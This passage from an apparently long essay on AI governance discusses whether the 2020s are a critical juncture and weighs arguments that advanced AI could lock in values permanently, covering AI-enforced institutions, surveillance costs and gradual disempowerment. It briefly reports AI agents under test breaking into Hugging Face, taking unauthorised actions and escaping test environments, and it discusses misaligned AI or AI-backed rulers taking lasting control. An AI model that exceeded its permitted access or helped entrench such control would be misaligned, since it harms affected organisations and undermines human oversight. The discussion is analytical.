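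Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reaches a partly similar conclusion from a longer history. He finds that even the printing press and nuclear weapons led to new institutions that made them governable, though he thinks AI could still have catastrophic effects in rare cases. He also proposes tests for whether this time is different, and evidence from late 2026 bears on several of them. Computing power still limits progress, which fits the normal pattern. The evidence on self-improvement is less reassuring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But people still supervised the work, and his test requires improvement without human oversight. Another test is whether audits reliably reduce harm, and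 most of the promised audits have not begun.

The strongest evidence against relying on slow adoption is that AI can cause some harm before it is widely adopted. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the break-in did not depend on any hospital or law firm adopting them. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Similarly, a published model that helped one person to make a weapon could do great damage even if most businesses never used it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about the economy than about what happens inside a laboratory.

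Institutions can sometimes react quickly. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers formed an emergency group to review it, and within three days the White House had said that such discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Nobody can withdraw the discovery, but there may be time to replace the standards. Legislatures are slower, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

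### Whether this period is a critical juncture

Under the definition that requires a critical juncture to leave a legacy, it is too early to call these years one. In David Collier's five steps, the incidents of 2026 look most like the shock that comes before a critical juncture. The accord, the dialogue and the pacing proposals are too new for opponents to have contested them, let alone for them to have survived a change of government.

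Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a period, short compared with what follows, in which decisions are unusually likely to affect a particular outcome. Whether the present qualifies depends on the outcome. The evidence is weak for the final form of American AI law, because Congress could pass much the same law in 2029 as in 2027. The case is stronger for governments' ability to restrain the training of dangerous models. If Barnett is right that building or releasing such a model is almost impossible to reverse, decisions made before then have an influence that later ones cannot have. But this does not show that such a model is near, so the period of unusual influence could last for many years, which would fit poorly with the requirement that it be short.

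We also can't calculate temporal leverage, the ratio of the time after a juncture to the juncture's length, because nobody knows when this one will end and people can reasonably disagree about when it began. For a historian explaining who controls frontier AI at the end of 2036, three plausible pairs of start and end dates give very different ratios.

| Assumed start | Assumed end | Length | Time to outcome | Temporal leverage | Natural logarithm |
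|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, with the employees' statement | End of 2026 | 0.5 years | 10 years | 20 | 3.0 |
| End of 2022, with ChatGPT | End of 2026 | 4 years | 10 years | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| End of 2022, with ChatGPT | End of 2029 | 7 years | 7 years | 1 | 0 |

With the last set of dates, Capoccia and Kelemen's score would be zero no matter how much the probabilities had changed. Those probabilities and the outcome are also unknown.

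Soifer's permissive conditions, the loosening of the constraints that normally prevent change, are easier to observe. The best evidence is that some companies that would normally resist regulation are asking for it. The security incidents have also brought federal investigators into an industry that the administration prefers to leave alone. Republican setbacks in the November midterm elections may weaken some opponents of new laws. The American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at two meetings in two months.

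Other constraints remain. The White House still opposes broad legislation, and a president can veto a bill. Competition for chips continues to strain relations between the two countries. The companies' requests may also be less of a change than they seem, since a firm can ask for a law it doesn't expect to pass, or for one that could benefit it by burdening smaller rivals.

Frontier AI policy mostly lacks a productive condition, such as a coalition strong enough to choose one kind of change and enact it. Amodei wants a waiting period between generations of models, OpenAI's leaders want a limit on how capable systems can become, Casar and Sanders want a ban, and the administration wants companies to police themselves. Britain's electoral reformers waited more than half a century for the Reform Act. Supporters of slower AI development could wait as long, or one serious incident could unite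 enough of them to pass a law within months.

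## Arguments that advanced AI could make a choice permanent

Laws and constitutions end partly because the people who uphold them change their minds, lose wars and die. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change, so that a choice made this century might hold for as long as civilisation exists.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument, in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say that a feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a certain time if how it will turn out is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

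Their main concern is "global value lock-in", a change after which powerful people and organisations all hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt others.

The uncertainty in Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather as random. This observer resembles the one in Arthur's model, but the two ideas of lock-in differ. In the worked example of Arthur's model, a technology five adopters short of lock-in already has an 87.5 per cent chance of winning. On Finnveden and colleagues' definition, much of the locking in has therefore happened, even though everyone still buys their favourite. Their definition also doesn't require increasing returns or switching costs. Human extinction counts as lock-in because it settles the future, although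 nothing reinforces it.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. A ruler might be able to abandon a policy but never want to. The usual definition, in which leaving a path has become too costly or too unlikely, covers both inability and unwillingness.

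Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, can happen over centuries, with no decisive moment and perhaps without anyone choosing it, whereas a critical juncture has to be short and depend on people's decisions. In this literature, lock-in can also last for millions of years, while Collier and Collier accepted that every legacy of a critical juncture must end.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

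Finnveden and colleagues argue in five steps that AGI would make it technically feasible for a world government to ban a certain weapon forever.

The government must first store its goal without losing any detail. Written laws are ambiguous, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But the government could train an AI system to understand the ban's purpose and judge new cases, then save it digitally and correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

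The next step is to keep copies in many places, so that if an earthquake destroys one data centre, the government can replace what it lost from copies elsewhere. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy every copy.

The working AI systems still have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might change their values. The government could therefore check them against the saved original. For a difficult case, it would start several fresh copies of the original, give them the facts in different orders and compare their judgments. Between cases, it could reset ordinary systems to a tested state. Comparing copies removes random errors but not a flaw that every copy inherited. If some argument regularly led the copies to disagree, a sufficiently cautious government could keep its systems away from that argument, or even halt philosophy and technological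 progress.

AI would also enforce the ban. A human regime can fall because its soldiers refuse to fire or its officials join a coup, but loyal AI systems would not defect. They could also watch for people secretly building the weapon. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. At the slower rate, watching everyone would cost about $20 trillion a year after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the government would need to watch everyone constantly, since it would mainly have to stop people acquiring very destructive weapons or escaping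 into space.

Finally, rivals must be unable to interfere. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, then consider what else could end it. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it would not depend on crops and could store enough energy to last years without sunlight. The main remaining threat is an alien civilisation, which they think we are unlikely to meet for billions of years.

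They consider the arguments about storage and outside interference solid, and the argument about keeping AI systems loyal less certain. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They do not claim that anyone will build such a society, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change.

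### MacAskill's case for expecting permanence

The philosopher William MacAskill makes that stronger claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is answering the view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything we do now will wash out over a long enough time. To refute it, he needs effects that meet three requirements:

- They are path dependent, so they could easily not have occurred.
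- They are extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life.
- They predictably change the expected value of the future.

MacAskill's first two requirements cover most of the five conditions used earlier for a durably consequential decision, but he doesn't require that only a few actors make the choice. His requirement about value has no counterpart in Arthur's model or in the study of critical junctures. A historian can show that Argentina's labour politics had a legacy without deciding whether that legacy was good.

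MacAskill gives seven mechanisms, in two groups.

| Group | Mechanism | How it could make a choice last |
|---|---|---|
| More control | AGI-based institutions | AI enforces a constitution and never changes its goals |
| More control | Immortality | Rulers, or digital copies of them, need not hand over power |
| More control | Designed beings | Rulers choose the values of the next generation, mostly AI |
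| More control | Self-modification | People make their own beliefs impossible to change |
| Less disruption | Extreme technological advancement | Few inventions remain that could upset the balance of power |
| Less disruption | Global concentration of power | No rival country or company forces change |
| Less disruption | Defence dominance | Every group can hold what it has, even if nobody rules them all |

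He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need a police force, because he could design citizens who sincerely approved of him. Defence dominance could produce a lasting result without a dictator. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first can keep them indefinitely, so the rules for allocating them would matter for as long as the settlers' heirs kept control.

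MacAskill calls one dynamic "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders of a world government might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. If the periods kept doubling, seventeen of them would cover about 1.3 million years. With a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, the leaders would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting that long. By contrast, an institution with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

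The argument therefore depends on the leaders' security growing as fast as the period it must cover. Existing constitutions become only somewhat safer with age. MacAskill nevertheless suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may already have reached escape velocity. This would be true if the United States developed superintelligence first and then built AI-enforced institutions on the framers' liberal ideas.

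MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgment, not the output of a model. As an illustration, suppose the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. On this view, the century matters a great deal but leaves much undecided.

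### Which premises have support

The case for permanence depends on four premises: that people can build aligned and stable AI, that power becomes concentrated, that whoever holds it wants permanence, and that outside shocks end.

Part of the premise about AI relies on ordinary engineering, since people already copy software exactly and correct errors in storage. But making AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal is an unsolved problem, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026 show that developers can't yet depend on such systems to stay within limits. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need AI only as capable as a human and could use slow, expensive methods with no competitor rushing it.

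The institution can take its time making AI trustworthy only once it is dominant, but it would probably need trustworthy AI to become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if companies deploy AGI widely before solving this problem, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They expect misaligned AI to end up in control in that case, an outcome that might be permanent even though no human ruler chose it.

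Today's AI market, in which no closed model since GPT-4 has led for long, gives little support to the argument that AI could concentrate power. Supporters of the argument expect this to change once AI automates research. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that being first by a few months could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. For a four-month lead to equal 300 years of progress at the old rate, research would have to run about 900 times as fast. Anthropic had not seen even a sustained doubling in research speed by September 2026. MacAskill also expects one country or alliance to become much more powerful than the rest. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI ever faster, starting within ten years at more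 than one in three.

MacAskill describes ways a choice could become permanent without a single ruler. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's systems would do. Researchers can't yet verify this. Defence dominance could also make a choice permanent, but he acknowledges that it has always been temporary on Earth, where new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. The idea that it would be permanent in space is conjecture.

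The desire for permanence is easier to document. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of other gods and gave monuments names that proclaimed they would last for ever, though traditional religion returned after his death. MacAskill lists purges from the thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot's Cambodia. These examples show rulers trying to destroy their opponents, but only some show an attempt to control the distant future. MacAskill answers that someone who has held power for ten years usually has the same reasons to want another ten, especially if they no longer expect to die.

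Karnofsky adds that a society opposed to lock-in has to resist it again and again, whereas a few years under one that favours it might be enough. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 per cent a year, the probability that it had happened would be 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. This calculation assumes that the annual chance never falls and that nobody can escape afterwards. Page's theorem casts doubt on the second assumption, so the case for permanence has to show that escape becomes permanently impossible. A footnote in Forethought's *better futures*, a collection that includes MacAskill's essay, likewise compares lock-in to an absorbing state, the counterpart of the barriers in Arthur's model.

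Natural disasters are the easiest outside shocks to rule out, because we know roughly how often they occur and a rich civilisation could prepare for them. An end to disruptive invention is much more speculative. MacAskill expects innovation to slow as people exhaust the possible discoveries, but nobody knows how many remain or how long finding them would take.

If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. Neither figure is a forecast, because the real probabilities are unknown and one premise can sometimes replace another. But the conclusion can be improbable even if every premise looks plausible.

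Even a choice with permanent effects might not meet the requirement about value, because people would have to know now which option is better. MacAskill's strongest example of an outcome to avoid is global dictatorship. He argues that the people most likely to seize that much power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. For many other choices, such as how to allocate star systems, it is much less clear which option would be better in a million years.

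### Takeover or competition

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He thought MacAskill had mixed up two ways values could stop changing. In a takeover, one immortal power with stable values rules the world and prevents any deviation. Under competition, nobody is in charge, but in a stable environment the values that best help their holders survive and spread become the most common.

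Hanson argued that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it deteriorates. He also doubted that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning could not change. He thought a takeover would require one AI system to improve so fast that it overtook the rest of humanity, which he considered unlikely.

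Finnveden and colleagues' design partly addresses this. They accept that an AGI may store its values the way humans seem to, spread across habits and intuitions, and they rely on resets and comparisons instead of a separate store of values. An institution that could consult unchanged copies of its founders would avoid the drift that firms undergo when they lose theirs. Hanson's point still has some force, because an old saved system would have to learn more and more to understand new cases, and each lesson might alter its judgment. Stopping all technological and social change would solve this, but it would be an enormous sacrifice.

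Hanson was more worried about attempts to prevent lock-in. MacAskill favours a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to protect such a debate, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze values. He guessed that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under competition. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill also applies the idea of escape velocity to reflection, suggesting that short periods of it could lead to longer ones. Longer periods would be welcome if the debate stayed open, but they would also give the people running it more time to entrench themselves.

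In 2021, Karnofsky had replied to an earlier version of Hanson's criticism. He thought technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, including death, the replacement of generations, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what their citizens are doing. He conceded that competition between societies was an exception, since governments could still attack one another. That competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

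Karnofsky thought the result might be predictable even if competition continued, because the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive beings would probably take over most of the galaxy. He distinguished three possible futures: governments lock in whatever they like, competition leads to a predictable outcome, or society stays open to change, perhaps because people deliberately protect that openness. This century would be exceptionally important if it determined which future we get.

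This is a good defence of the century's importance, but it weakens the claim that early choices determine the future. If competition selects the same values whatever people do first, the future is predictable, as Page thought the petrol car's success was, and no early decision explains it. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in this part of his thinking.

### What past instability shows

A simpler objection is that nothing has stayed fixed so far. MacAskill claims that history shows early flexibility followed by rigidity, which *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls contentious. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The analogy makes the idea clear, but a roulette wheel stops because of friction,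 so he still has to identify something that would slow historical change.

Finnveden and colleagues list what has ended past regimes. Foreign armies destroyed the Aztec empire and ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after twelve years. New technology has also changed values, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. The researchers argue that a dominant AI-run institution would face no foreign army and that new inventions would not threaten it by helping a weak rival.

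The evidence on how much leaders' deaths change regimes is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to prolong a typical regime, and making one permanent would depend mostly on loyal AI enforcers.

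History is strong evidence that human institutions as we know them do not rule permanently, but it is weaker evidence about institutions run by machines that nobody has built yet.

### Losing control without a decision

People could also lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives, and defines human control as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. That capacity could disappear through many local decisions to hand tasks to AI, most of them sensible. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because its competitors do, and a ministry might let AI draft its budget because the drafts are better. Either could reverse its own decision, but this would become harder as staff lost the relevant skills and other organisations came to depend on the new arrangement.

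Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They expect AI to replace people as workers and decision-makers, to produce much of what people read and watch, and to run governments that no longer need citizens' participation. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related process in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until it collapses. As on Arthur's island, the changes in these scenarios reinforce themselves and become hard to reverse without a few actors choosing the outcome.

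*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, drawing on Arthur. In its model, institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. People's values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all groups, and the best-connected people's influence spreads furthest. Values chosen by a developer also bring different groups' values closer together, even if the groups have little influence on one another. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they show how such a process could work but not that one is under way.

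A slow loss of control would be hard to notice in time, so Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to look for the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in control might be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would run so smoothly. His main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat people as largely passive, so they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, and voters can demand new rules. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Those who lose work to AI may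 organise more effectively, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform global decline unlikely.

Jedlička thinks that responses to the *expected* arrival of transformative AI may become powerful enough to redirect its development, a point he calls a "social singularity". Warnings about AI could then keep their own predictions from coming true. The 2026 campaigns to slow AI development are responses of this kind, though they have not yet been powerful enough to redirect it.

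His historical examples also support the other side, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and the machines stayed. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces would keep any revolution in check. Finnveden and colleagues' argument about loyal enforcers also suggests this. Resistance is therefore likely to work best while employers still need workers and governments still need human soldiers.

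Jedlička offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures that people consider, not to predict what will happen. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. He notes that a government that suppressed the unrest might strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. In that case, the few people who controlled the security forces could make the decisive choice, though no such choice had started the process.
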